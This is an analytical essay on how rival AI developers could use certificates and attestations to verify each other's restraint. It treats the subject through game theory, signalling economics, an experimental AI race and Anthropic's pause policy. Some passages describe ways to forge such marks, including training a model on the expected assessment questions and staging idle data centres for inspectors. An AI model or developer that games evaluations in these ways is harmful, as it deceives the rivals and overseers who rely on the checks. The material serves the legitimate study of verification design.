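# Certificates and attestations between rival AI developers, and what makes them hard to forge

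## The parties, the mark and the ways to fake it

A certificate or an attestation lets one party rely on something it has not seen itself. Shoppers rely on them as evidence that a kettle is safely wired, and hospitals as evidence that a surgeon is trained. Some writers on AI policy have proposed using them between competitors, so that one AI developer could rely on a certificate or attestation shown by a rival.

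Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each plan a large training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model), and each thinks its run would be dangerous without another six months of safety work. Each would wait if it were sure the other was waiting. Neither will wait alone, because it would lose ground and the other's dangerous run would go ahead anyway. Alder then sends Birch a certificate in which an outside body attests that it has examined Alder's data centres and records and found that the run has not started. Birch has to decide whether to delay its own run based on that document. If Alder could have got the same document for little money while secretly training, Birch has learned nothing from it. The companies are invented, but the problem is current. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, pledged in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators.

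A certificate is a statement by a third party that a developer, a model or a practice meets a stated standard. An attestation is a statement that one particular fact is true, signed by the developer, an auditor or a piece of hardware. A mark is any certificate or attestation that a developer shows to a rival as a reason for trust. Forgery here means obtaining or displaying a mark without the property it stands for, so a developer that gets a genuine certificate by rigging the test has forged the mark.

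Standards bodies define these terms a little differently. In the international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an attestation is any formal statement that something has been shown to meet set requirements, and a certification is an attestation issued by a third party. Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces these definitions in its *Attestation* and *Certification*. *Conformity assessment* defines a third party as someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the thing under assessment. A consultant whom Alder hires and controls is still a first party, and Birch's own engineers, if Alder let them in, would presumably be a second party. The document also separates verification, which confirms claims about past events, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A certifier can verify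 that Alder has not started the run, but the certificate is much weaker support for the claim that Alder will not start it next month.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to apply the management literature on certification to AI, and its names for the parties are useful. The applicant (Alder) controls the object of certification, here its training programme. An assessor examines the object and a certifier issues the certificate, though one body may do both. The audience is whoever the certificate informs, here Birch. If the applicant is also the certifier, the result is self-certification, which has an obvious conflict of interest.

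On their account, certification can fail in two ways. In symbol-substance decoupling, the certificate (the symbol) misdescribes the object (the substance). For example, Alder may have its certificate but be training anyway, or the certifier may have refused Alder a certificate even though it is waiting. In means-ends decoupling, the certificate is accurate but the standard does not achieve its purpose. If the standard forbids any single run above some amount of computation, Alder could split the work into smaller runs, pass honestly and leave Birch no safer. That would not be forgery, and better testing would not fix it, because the fault lies in the standard.

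The framework is more useful than the evidence on AI presented with it. Cihon and colleagues rated four categories of certification programme using seven examples, and they say the ratings are their own judgment. For third-party certification of AI systems, they rate the coupling of symbol and substance as high in their summary table but medium in their text. Some of the programmes were still proposals, and Malta's had launched but received no applications. The intended audiences were mostly customers, employers and governments. Only one sentence deals with rivals, suggesting that certifying AI research programmes might promote trust among competing groups. The older schemes they review give more grounds for optimism. Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, found a significant correlation between holding the certificate and actually having the practices in place, though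 this doesn't show how much the certificate itself contributed.

### Hidden quality

Birch's difficulty is an old one in economics. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad (the lemons) and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and the price buyers will pay. In Akerlof's worked example, no cars sell at any price, even though buyers value every car 50% more than sellers do. A developer that waits without a believable mark is like the owner of a good car. Its rival treats it the same as a developer that only claims to be waiting, even though it has actually delayed its work.

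A used car's faults show up after some months of driving, but some goods have qualities that buyers can't check even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these credence qualities. *Quality Signaling through Certification* (Auriol and Schilizzi, 2003) distinguishes them from search qualities, such as a shoe's colour, which buyers can inspect before paying, and experience qualities, such as taste, which buyers learn by consuming the product. Its example of a credence quality is whether a child or an adult sewed a shirt. The shirt is the same either way, but many people would pay more to be sure that no child sewed it.

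A seller can vouch for an experience quality by offering a guarantee. If the courts will enforce it and the penalty is large enough, the seller does best by delivering what it promised. In Auriol and Schilizzi's model this costs next to nothing, because sellers keep their word and the guarantee never has to pay out. The same guarantee doesn't work for a credence quality, because buyers never discover that a payment is due. Producers then supply the lowest quality they can, and if that quality is worthless the market disappears. Certification prevents this in the model by letting buyers read the quality off a label. But Auriol and Schilizzi deliberately set aside whether the certification is credible, which is the question Birch has to answer.

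Cihon and colleagues use "credence" more loosely, for qualities that outsiders can detect only over repeated observations or at great cost. They reserve "Potemkin" for qualities that only insiders can know, such as how thoroughly a company tested a system before release. Alder's delay could belong in either category. Birch will work out what happened if Alder releases a suspiciously strong model a year later, but may never know if Alder keeps the model for its own use. Either way, any evidence will come too late for the decision Birch has to make now.

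### Three routes to a false mark

A developer that lacks the certified property can fake the mark itself, fake the thing that the assessor tests, or corrupt the certifier.

Energy Star is the US Environmental Protection Agency's label for efficient appliances. *Certification mark applications*, a guide from the US trademark office (USPTO), explains that the agency owns the label, but the companies whose products it has certified display it. The crudest way to forge the mark is to print it on a product the agency never approved, such as a dishwasher. This is easy and doesn't require tampering with a test. The deterrents are trademark law and the chance that somebody asks the agency whether it certified the product.

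Between AI developers, a digital signature or a phone call to the certifier should stop simple copying of certificates. But a genuine certificate can still be presented for the wrong thing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) says that anyone viewing a certificate for an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks such as buying goods online) should be able to check both that its claims are true and that it belongs to that agent. Alder, which owns five data centres, could pass the first check but fail the second by showing a true certificate that covers only one of them.

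Faking the thing tested takes more skill. Akerlof mentions that housewives in India had to pick stones out of rice from the bazaar. Buyers checked the rice by looking at it, so sellers deliberately mixed in stones of the same colour and shape as the grains. Alder might similarly walk the assessor through idle halls while the run goes ahead on rented machines elsewhere. If the certificate concerned a model's behaviour, Alder could train the model on the questions it expected the assessor to ask. Cihon and colleagues draw two countermeasures from the management literature. Assessors should gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and they should assess continuously. Both help because a forger needs to know the test in advance to prepare a fake that passes it.

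A certificate can also be unreliable because of the certifier. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, gave websites a seal for their privacy policies, but Chan and colleagues recount that it often carried out none of the checks it claimed to make. They also cite a 2009 study by Edelman in which sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Presumably, a seal that involves little scrutiny appeals most to sites that would fail a closer check. A lazy or incompetent certifier is as useful to a forger as a bribed one. Cihon and colleagues worried about a milder case, a planned Danish label for IT security and data ethics. One organisation, dependent on certification fees, would set the criteria, review the applications and do the audits.

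A forger needs only one of these routes and will take the easiest. An unbreakable signature on the certificate adds little protection if the certifier signs whatever it receives.

### A rival as the audience

Most of what economists know about marks comes from shops, and Birch is an odd sort of shopper.

Birch knows the subject. Shoppers are often unsure what standard a label stands for, and *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) shows that even a little uncertainty about this can reduce or eliminate the label's value to firms. Birch can read the standard, may have helped to write it, and employs people who do the same work as Alder's. Some evidence suggests that such knowledge protects people. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) reports a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven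 major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors may differ from other patients in other ways, so the gap is only a hint. A doctor can also examine the patient, whereas Birch cannot see into Alder's data centres and uses its expertise mostly to judge the test.

Birch is suspicious too, and may distrust even a sound certificate. Harbaugh and his co-authors find that consumers doubt a label's standard most when a product with a bad reputation carries it. Something similar probably holds between rivals. If Birch already thinks badly of Alder, the certificate may lower Birch's opinion of the certifier rather than raise its opinion of Alder.

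Unlike a shopper, who has no use for a factory's blueprints, Birch may well want the secrets behind Alder's evidence. *Market for Lemons*, a chapter of an open economics textbook, illustrates the general problem with the example of an inventor whose idea nobody can verify unless the inventor reveals it. Alder's training logs would be excellent evidence of what it has trained, but they would also show Birch how Alder did it. Alder therefore has a reason to withhold them whether or not it is honest, so Birch cannot infer much from a refusal. This is a large part of the case for having a third party certify Alder's claims, although the certifier could be corrupted.

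The mark's value also comes from a different source. In a shop, it depends on how much more thousands of buyers will pay for a labelled product, and no single buyer matters. Between two developers, the mark is worth whatever Alder gains from Birch's response, so the more Birch trusts it, the more Alder can gain by faking it. If Birch ignores certificates, nobody gains from earning or forging one. If Birch would postpone a very expensive training run because of a certificate, a false one is worth a great deal, perhaps more than a true one, since Alder can keep training while Birch waits.

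Finally, Birch may be unable to recover from even one forgery. Akerlof pointed out that a brand name lets consumers retaliate, because they can stop buying. A cheated shopper has lost only the price of a shirt. By the time Birch discovers a forgery, Alder may have a lead that Birch cannot close, or the unsafe run may have done irreversible harm. Cihon and colleagues have a similar reservation about relying on lawsuits to keep self-certifiers honest, since in high-risk uses the first harm could already be catastrophic. Birch will also see only a handful of certificates from a handful of developers, whereas shoppers can pool years of experience with a label. The damage from one forgery depends on what Birch has agreed to do in response to the mark. If Birch agreed to wait one week at a time, with a fresh certificate required each week, it would lose less to a forgery it caught early than if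 it had agreed to wait six months.

### The quantities involved

Eight symbols cover what Alder and Birch each have to weigh.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the mark | What the holder gains when a rival believes the mark and acts on it |
| c | Compliance cost | What it costs to have the certified property and take the test, fee included |
| k | Forging cost | What one attempt at forgery costs, fee included |
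| L | Penalty | What an applicant loses when the test fails it |
| s | Honest pass rate | The probability that a compliant developer passes |
| f | False pass rate | The probability that a forger passes |
| p | Prior | The rival's probability, before seeing any mark, that the developer complies |
| a | Forging share | The share of non-compliant developers that try to forge |

For Alder, c comes mostly from the delay, and the certifier's fee is likely to be small in comparison. A forger avoids the delay and spends k instead, perhaps on renting machines in another country or on a cooperative certifier. A forger that spends more can usually get a better chance of passing.

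The penalty L falls on every applicant that fails, not only on forgers, and unless s equals 1 some compliant developers will fail. Cihon and colleagues relay advice that failing should carry a heavy penalty and that the assessment should not be so onerous that applicants who would pass stay away. These two aims conflict when the test is erratic, because a heavy penalty then drives away honest applicants even if the test is cheap and quick.

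Birch starts with p, a judgment about Alder's character and incentives that may be little better than a guess. Birch cannot observe a either, but it can reason about it, since a developer will try to forge the mark only if it expects to benefit. Birch hopes for a separating equilibrium, a stable situation in which only compliant developers find it worthwhile to seek the mark. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's model of signalling.

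## How sure a rival must be before it acts on a mark

Birch has Alder's certificate and must decide whether to postpone its own training run. It can't be certain that Alder has stopped, so it needs to know how confident it must be before postponing. That depends on what Birch stands to gain and lose, and on how often a developer that hasn't stopped could show the same certificate.

Let g be what Birch gains by holding back, instead of racing, when Alder really is holding back. Let d be what Birch loses by holding back, instead of racing, when Alder is secretly racing. If Birch puts probability q on Alder's compliance, then holding back gains it g with probability q and costs it d with probability 1 − q. So Birch should hold back if

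q·g ≥ (1 − q)·d, or equivalently q ≥ d/(g + d).

The fraction d/(g + d) is Birch's threshold belief. If waiting alone would hurt Birch nine times as much as mutual restraint would help it (d = 9, g = 1), Birch needs to be 90% sure that Alder will wait too. If the numbers are reversed, 10% is enough. Only the ratio of d to g matters, so Birch doesn't have to put a dollar value on either.

### What a certificate adds

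Before seeing the certificate, Birch gives Alder a probability p of complying. Suppose that every compliant developer applies for the certificate. A compliant developer then shows one with probability s, the honest pass rate. A non-compliant developer shows one with probability a·f, because a share a of them try to forge it (which depends on whether forging pays) and a fraction f of those get through (which somebody has to measure by attacking the test). By Bayes' rule, seeing the certificate multiplies Birch's odds on compliance, p/(1 − p), by the ratio s/(a·f). Birch acts if the new odds reach d/g, so the certificate is good enough when

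s/(a·f) ≥ (d/g) · (1 − p)/p.

Suppose Birch thinks Alder is as likely to comply as not (p = 0.5), with d = 9, g = 1 and s = 0.9. The right-hand side is 9, so a·f can be at most 0.1. If every non-compliant developer tried to forge the certificate, the test would have to stop at least nine in ten of them. If only a fifth tried, the test could let through up to half of those that did.

If Birch is nearly sure Alder will cheat (p = 0.05) but has g = 9 and d = 1, the right-hand side is about 2.1, and a·f can be as high as 0.43. With a test that poor, Birch still puts the probability that Alder is cheating at about 90% after seeing the certificate. It holds back anyway, because mutual restraint is worth so much that a one in ten chance of it justifies the risk.

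The table gives the highest a·f that Birch can tolerate for various priors, with s = 0.9 throughout.

| Threshold belief | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (d = 9, g = 1) | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 (d = g) | 0.047 | 0.225 | no mark needed |
| 0.1 (d = 1, g = 9) | 0.43 | no mark needed | no mark needed |

A suspicious Birch with a lot to lose can tolerate only one forged certificate for every 200 non-compliant developers. Probably no one could demonstrate a rate that low among a handful of companies, each of which might apply a few times a year.

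Introducing a mark can do harm when Birch doesn't need one. Suppose p = 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1, so that Birch would have held back without any evidence. Someone then sets up a test with s = 0.9 and a·f = 0.4, and Alder, which is complying, fails by chance. Birch's belief in Alder drops from 20% to 4%, below the threshold, and Birch starts its run. An erratic test can therefore end restraint that would have held without it, as well as scare off honest applicants.

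### Trust dilemmas and prisoner's dilemmas

All of this assumes that g is positive, meaning that Birch would want to hold back if it were certain that Alder was doing so. Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after a parable in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. There are two stable outcomes, one where both developers hold back and one where both race, because in either case neither developer wants to change course alone. Both would prefer that both hold back, but each doubts that the other will. Birch lacks evidence of Alder's restraint, and even weak evidence may change its decision.

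In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for Birch whatever Alder does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out a payoff table for the view, which it rejects, that nations should race to build AI that matches people in all areas. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. So g is 3 − 4 = −1 and d is 2 − 0 = 2, and the threshold formula returns 2, or 200% certainty, which is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the particular numbers, but g is negative for any payoffs in the same order. Even a flawless certificate that Alder was holding back wouldn't give Birch a reason to do the same, since Birch would get 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back.

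*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from a formula in which each side's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number measuring the intensity of the rivalry. If pausing lowers Birch's capability by x units, it lowers Birch's security by x units whether or not Alder pauses too. So g is −x, d is x, and no belief about Alder can make pausing worthwhile. This is because the formula leaves out any loss to Birch from its own dangerous run. The paper's justification for the omission is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, whereas misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) is a prospective one. Even with that loss left out, the two sides would gain from pausing together only if ψ were greater than 1.

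Escaping a prisoner's dilemma takes more than a single certificate. One way out is for Alder to hold back only as long as Birch does. If Alder would notice Birch racing and respond quickly, Birch can no longer get the 4 for racing alone. It has to choose between 3 for mutual restraint and 2 for a mutual race, so it does better by holding back. Alder then needs evidence about Birch as much as Birch needs evidence about Alder, so marks have to pass in both directions.

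Repetition works similarly. Keep the same payoffs and suppose that after each round there is a probability w of another. Each side tests the other every round, compliant developers always pass, and if anyone fails, both race from then on. Birch gains 1 by racing secretly for one round. With probability 1 − f it gets caught and loses 1 in every later round, of which it can expect w/(1 − w). Restraint is therefore worthwhile for Birch if w is at least 1/(2 − f). That threshold is 0.5 for a perfect test (f = 0), about 0.67 for a test that misses half of the cheats, and about 0.91 for one that misses nine in ten. So a bad test can still support restraint if both sides expect to deal with each other for a long time. But AI developers may not expect that. If one round of secret racing could produce a lead that nobody can overturn, w is close to zero and the threat of later retaliation doesn't deter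 anyone.

### The argument that weak verification is enough

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the best-known case that rivals could manage with imperfect checks. They write about states rather than companies, and about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task. They grant the assumptions of those who want America to race, which are that the first state with ASI gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about their own survival. They argue that racing is disastrous under those same assumptions. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack before the project was finished. A system able to overwhelm any army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even a controlled ASI would give a few people enough power at home to end democracy.

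If so, a state that believes its rival will hold back has no reason to build ASI, and the situation is a trust dilemma. A state in a trust dilemma never needs to be certain that its rival will hold back for restraint to be its better choice. Katzke and Futerman add that the confidence it needs falls as the gap in payoffs between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, and that with ASI the gap is very wide. They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still work.

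The first part is right, since d/(g + d) is below 1 whenever g and d are both positive. The step from a wide gap to a low threshold is weaker. The illustrative table gives each side 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (This reads the column player's payoff first. In the usual order, restraint would be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.) With these payoffs, g is 8, d is 1 and the threshold is 1/9, or about 11%, which supports the conclusion. But suppose racing alone paid 9 and holding back alone paid −8, with the other payoffs unchanged. The gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race would still be 9, and the game would still be a trust dilemma, but g would be 1, d would be 9 and the threshold would be 90%. How good verification must be depends on how tempting it is to race alone and how bad it is to be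 left behind, neither of which is included in the gap.

Another of their examples supports the higher figure. America is on the verge of ASI and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI if America doesn't, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own. America builds, because building carries a 10% chance of disaster and waiting carries a 20% chance. To prefer waiting, it would have to be at least 90% sure that China wouldn't build ASI. The threshold here is one minus the chance that racing ends in disaster, so a state would accept being only 10% sure of its rival's restraint only if it thought racing was 90% likely to end in disaster.

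Katzke and Futerman use the example to explain why a state might race despite an existential danger, and they would say that the 10% leaves out war and the collapse of democracy. If those risks brought the total to 50%, the threshold would fall to 50%. But g depends on the danger of building ASI when the rival has really stopped, and some of the danger they describe comes from haste, which a state could avoid if it knew its rival had stopped. If the chance of disaster were 50% in a race but 10% for a state working alone, the threshold would be about 83%.

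They also suggest that little verification might be needed, because two rational states that recognised each other as rational would see that neither had a reason to cheat. This doesn't seem to follow, because in a trust dilemma a rational state races if it expects the other to race. Birch can know that Alder is rational without knowing which of the two stable outcomes Alder expects.

People who think racing is worthwhile would mostly dispute the value of g. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect three of their arguments. The first is that advanced AI would bring large benefits, such as cures for diseases, and it's better to have them sooner. The second is that research on making AI safe may depend on having more capable systems to study, in which case waiting adds little safety. Both arguments lower g, and if they are strong enough they make it negative. The third is that AI may soon speed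 up its own development, so that a small lead quickly becomes decisive, which raises d. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing greatly increases the chance of catastrophe and might not let even the winner dominate, and they conclude that racing is generally in nobody's interest.

This dispute matters to Birch even if Birch has made up its own mind. Birch may be convinced that racing is a terrible mistake, so that its own g is large, but Alder may still believe that racing is in its interest. In that case Alder will cheat if it can, so Birch should set p low. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. A foreign rival that read this would have good reason to think American restraint less likely, whatever *The Manhattan Trap* had shown about America's interests.

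A company that loses the race may lose its business but, unlike a state, won't be conquered, so its d is probably smaller relative to its size. Its g may also be smaller, because a catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside the company, and it could be negative even if the world would gain a great deal from mutual restraint.

### What people do in a simulated race

The thresholds describe what a calculating Birch should do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives evidence of what people actually do. It paired online volunteers as rival companies and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in every round, whatever the other player chose. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned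 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. If they chose the same, each earned 2 points for Unsafe or 1 for Safe. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback that wiped out all of a player's earnings from the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only winners and tied players faced it.

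The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, with 64% in the group whose maximum risk was 10% and 56% in each of the other two groups. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and neither did a player's general appetite for risk. Their other findings all come from exploratory analysis.

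The rival's last move came out as the strongest influence. In one of the researchers' simpler models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, analysed the same data with a different method and attributed 48% of the predictive weight to the rival's last move. This isn't quite independent support, because Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors. In the model that the researchers had registered in advance, though, the effect of the rival's move narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

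The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the p-value was 0.048 in one version of the model and 0.113 in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead leaned slightly towards Unsafe instead. Pham and colleagues also found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, which is unsurprising because Unsafe is the faster move. The rules also gave players who were behind a special reason to gamble, since a setback could hit them only if they caught up, whereas a real catastrophe would also harm developers who were behind.

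Still, the experiment is relevant to marks because each player saw exactly what the other had just done. This was in effect a free and perfect certificate of past behaviour, and the players still chose Unsafe more often than not. But they seem to have cooperated more than their narrow interests required. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move would win the prize outright. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so it is worth about 99 points on average, against 59 for choosing Safe throughout. By that measure g was negative in every group, yet players tended to answer Safe with Safe. If people who run AI companies behave similarly, which is very uncertain, a credible sign of restraint might lead some of them to hold back too, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

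A laggard needs stronger proof than a leader does before it stops. Suppose Birch is a year behind and Alder, the leader, shows it a certificate of having paused. Birch stays a year behind if it pauses too, but it can use Alder's pause to catch up if it carries on. A laggard's g is therefore lower than a leader's, even without fear or impatience, and the standard of proof rises quickly as g falls. With p = 0.05 and d = 1, cutting g from 9 to 1 lowers the tolerable a·f from 0.43 to 0.047. A better certificate can't change what the laggard gains by stopping, so a leader that wants a laggard to stop may have to make stopping more attractive, for example by letting the laggard draw level first.

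Pham and colleagues also ran the race with AI models as players. Over the first five rounds, the average share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for one OpenAI model to 83% for one of Google's, compared with 56% for people. These results are not a reliable forecast of how AI advisers would react to a rival's certificate. When Pham and colleagues tested whether a small model from another family could follow the game, it recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the result of a move correctly only 22% of the time.

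### A pause that depends on rivals

In 2026 Anthropic changed its pause commitment from one that took little account of its rivals to one that depends on them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the original policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Other developers mattered only in exceptions to this rule. The first version anticipated that Anthropic might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, if a bad actor was scaling up recklessly. From version 2.0 the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic could therefore weaken its commitment on evidence that a rival was reckless, but its duty to pause didn't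 depend on evidence that rivals were showing restraint. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that duty. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

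The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it ties roughly to AI that could dramatically speed up research. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. A long lead makes d small, because a rival that races during a short delay still doesn't catch up. Anthropic therefore needs hardly any trust in its rivals' restraint, but it does need to know how far behind they are.

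The other situation is when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. This threshold for belief is stated in words, and it is demanding because it covers all the relevant competitors together. If there are four and Anthropic is 95% sure of each, independently, it is only about 81% sure of all four. To be 90% sure of all four, it would need to be more than 97% sure of each.

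Birch's situation falls between these two, with a competitor close behind and its safety in doubt. The February policy makes no commitment to delay in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the same conditions but adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, a clarification that dates from April. A competitor can't plan around that. It also can't tell how much evidence would count as strong, because Anthropic gives no figure, names no certificate and reserves the judgment for itself.

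That vagueness weakens the policy as a form of conditional restraint, which works best when the other side knows what it must show. But the policy encourages competitors to invest in "legible demonstrations" that they are putting safety first. Once all but one competitor had given convincing evidence, the last one's evidence could bind Anthropic to match its precautions or delay. That power would be valuable to a competitor that had taken the precautions, and perhaps even more valuable to one that had faked its evidence.

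## When forging a mark does not pay

Birch can rely on a certificate if few non-compliant developers hold one, which will be the case if forging one would leave them worse off. The standard model of the applicant's choice comes from labour economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can see a job applicant's level of education but not their ability.

### Able and less able workers

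*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) uses a small version of the model, in which a less able worker produces 1 and an able worker produces 2. Employers compete for workers, so they pay whatever they expect a worker to produce. The cost of education is its amount divided by the worker's ability, so the same course costs the less able worker twice as much. The course adds nothing to what either worker produces.

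Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with one unit of education and 1 to everyone else. An able worker who pays 0.5 for the course keeps 1.5, which is more than the wage of 1 without it. A less able worker would pay 1 for the course and keep 1, so gains nothing. The result is a separating equilibrium, in which only able workers take the course and the employers' belief that educated workers are more able is confirmed. Any requirement between one and two units would also work. Below one unit the less able workers would take the course too, and above two units nobody would.

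The course separates the workers because it costs them different amounts. If it cost each of them 0.5, both would take it, and if it cost each of them 1.5, neither would. But a course that cost the able worker 0.01 and the less able worker 1 would separate them. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on legal liability as a signal, includes a general proof that no message can separate the types of sender if every type faces the same cost for each message and gains the same from being believed.

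A signal can therefore stop working because the people it should screen out can now send it easily. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) estimates a model of workers who bid for contracts. Before language models could write applications, all workers could improve their chances by putting in more effort, but only the more able ones found it worthwhile. In a simulation that removed this signal to represent the effect of language models, hiring became far less meritocratic.

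Signalling can also leave honest senders worse off. If one worker in a hundred is less able and nobody takes the course, employers pay everyone the average, 1.99, and able workers keep all of it. With the course they keep only 1.5. Alder could be in a similar position if most developers were known to be honest, since it would be giving something up to distinguish itself from very few cheats. An employer's wage offer also rises smoothly with its confidence, but Birch either waits or doesn't, so Alder gains from a mark only if it raises Birch's confidence past the threshold for waiting.

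A missing mark is not always a bad sign either. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) models a job market where some employers can judge workers directly, though imperfectly. Some able workers then skip the course and take jobs with the better-informed employers. Birch is an expert too, so Alder might reasonably skip a costly certificate if it thought Birch could judge it without one.

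### The dispute over handicaps

Biologists have argued for decades about whether the burden a signal places on honest signallers is itself what makes the signal reliable. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail reliably signals its quality because it handicaps the bird. He later generalised this into the Handicap Principle, which holds that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". If he were right, a good certificate would have to burden the developers that deserved it.

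The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he said vindicated it. In the model, the same display harms low-quality males more than high-quality males. Better males display more, and females judge them correctly. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap".

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, accept that Grafen's model is logical but deny that it supports Zahavi, because none of its males wastes anything to prove his quality. Each invests the amount that is best for him, and better males invest more because display harms them less. Honesty depends on the relative harm of cheating, regardless of how much display harms honest males.

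In an earlier model by Magnus Enquist, which Penn and Számadó describe, two animals compete for a resource, and each can signal that it is strong or weak. Neither signal takes any effort to send. A weak animal that claims to be strong will scare off other weak ones, but it may also have to fight a strong one. If that danger outweighs the gain, weak animals admit to being weak, so the danger to a cheat is enough to keep the signals honest.

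Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove a more general version. (Penn is among the co-authors, so this is the same camp.) A signaller of quality q asks for an amount z of some resource, which would bring it a benefit B(z). The receiver does best by giving it ẑ. Signalling changes the signaller's payoff by

T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(ẑ)·(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)·(z − ẑ)² + …

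The signaller's total payoff is B + T. At z = ẑ, the second term cancels the marginal benefit of asking for more, so a small exaggeration gains nothing. With ε positive, the third term makes the payoff peak at ẑ. D(q) is the effect of signalling on an honest signaller, and it does not affect how much the signaller asks for. It can greatly reduce the payoff, leave it unchanged, or even increase it.

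Part of this dispute is about what counts as a handicap. Grafen and his critics agree that a low-quality sender must face a worse bargain than a high-quality one, which is the point that matters for certificates. The animal signaller in the formula bears D(q) whatever it asks for, but a developer can decline to apply. The burden on honest developers therefore determines whether they seek a certificate at all.

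Signals can also be useful without being completely honest. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated a standard model of one animal asking another for help. In their simulations, evolution was far more likely to produce partly honest signalling than handicap signalling.

### Three conditions

In Spence's model, the signal costs less for the worker who deserves it. Alder's certificate costs more to earn honestly than to forge. Actually delaying its run and taking the test might cost Alder 40, whereas pretending to delay might cost it 5. If every applicant got a certificate, every developer would pretend. A test can correct this because compliant developers pass it more often than forgers do.

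Suppose a developer cares about its average gain. A forger passes with probability f and gains V, and otherwise loses L. It pays k either way. A compliant developer passes with probability s and pays c. Their expected gains are

forging: f·V − (1 − f)·L − k

complying: s·V − (1 − s)·L − c

and a developer that doesn't apply gets 0. Rearranging these gives three conditions.

- Deterrence: forging is unprofitable if f ≤ (k + L)/(V + L).
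- Participation: honest developers apply if s ≥ (c + L)/(V + L).
- Compliance: complying beats forging if (s − f)(V + L) ≥ c − k.

The sum V + L appears in all three conditions because it is the difference in value between passing and failing. If V = 100, L = 50, k = 5 and c = 40, deterrence requires f to be at most 55/150, or about 0.37. Participation requires s to be at least 90/150, or 0.6. Compliance requires s to exceed f by at least 35/150, or about 0.23. A test that stopped two forgers in three would meet all three conditions, provided it passed at least 60% of the developers that deserved to pass.

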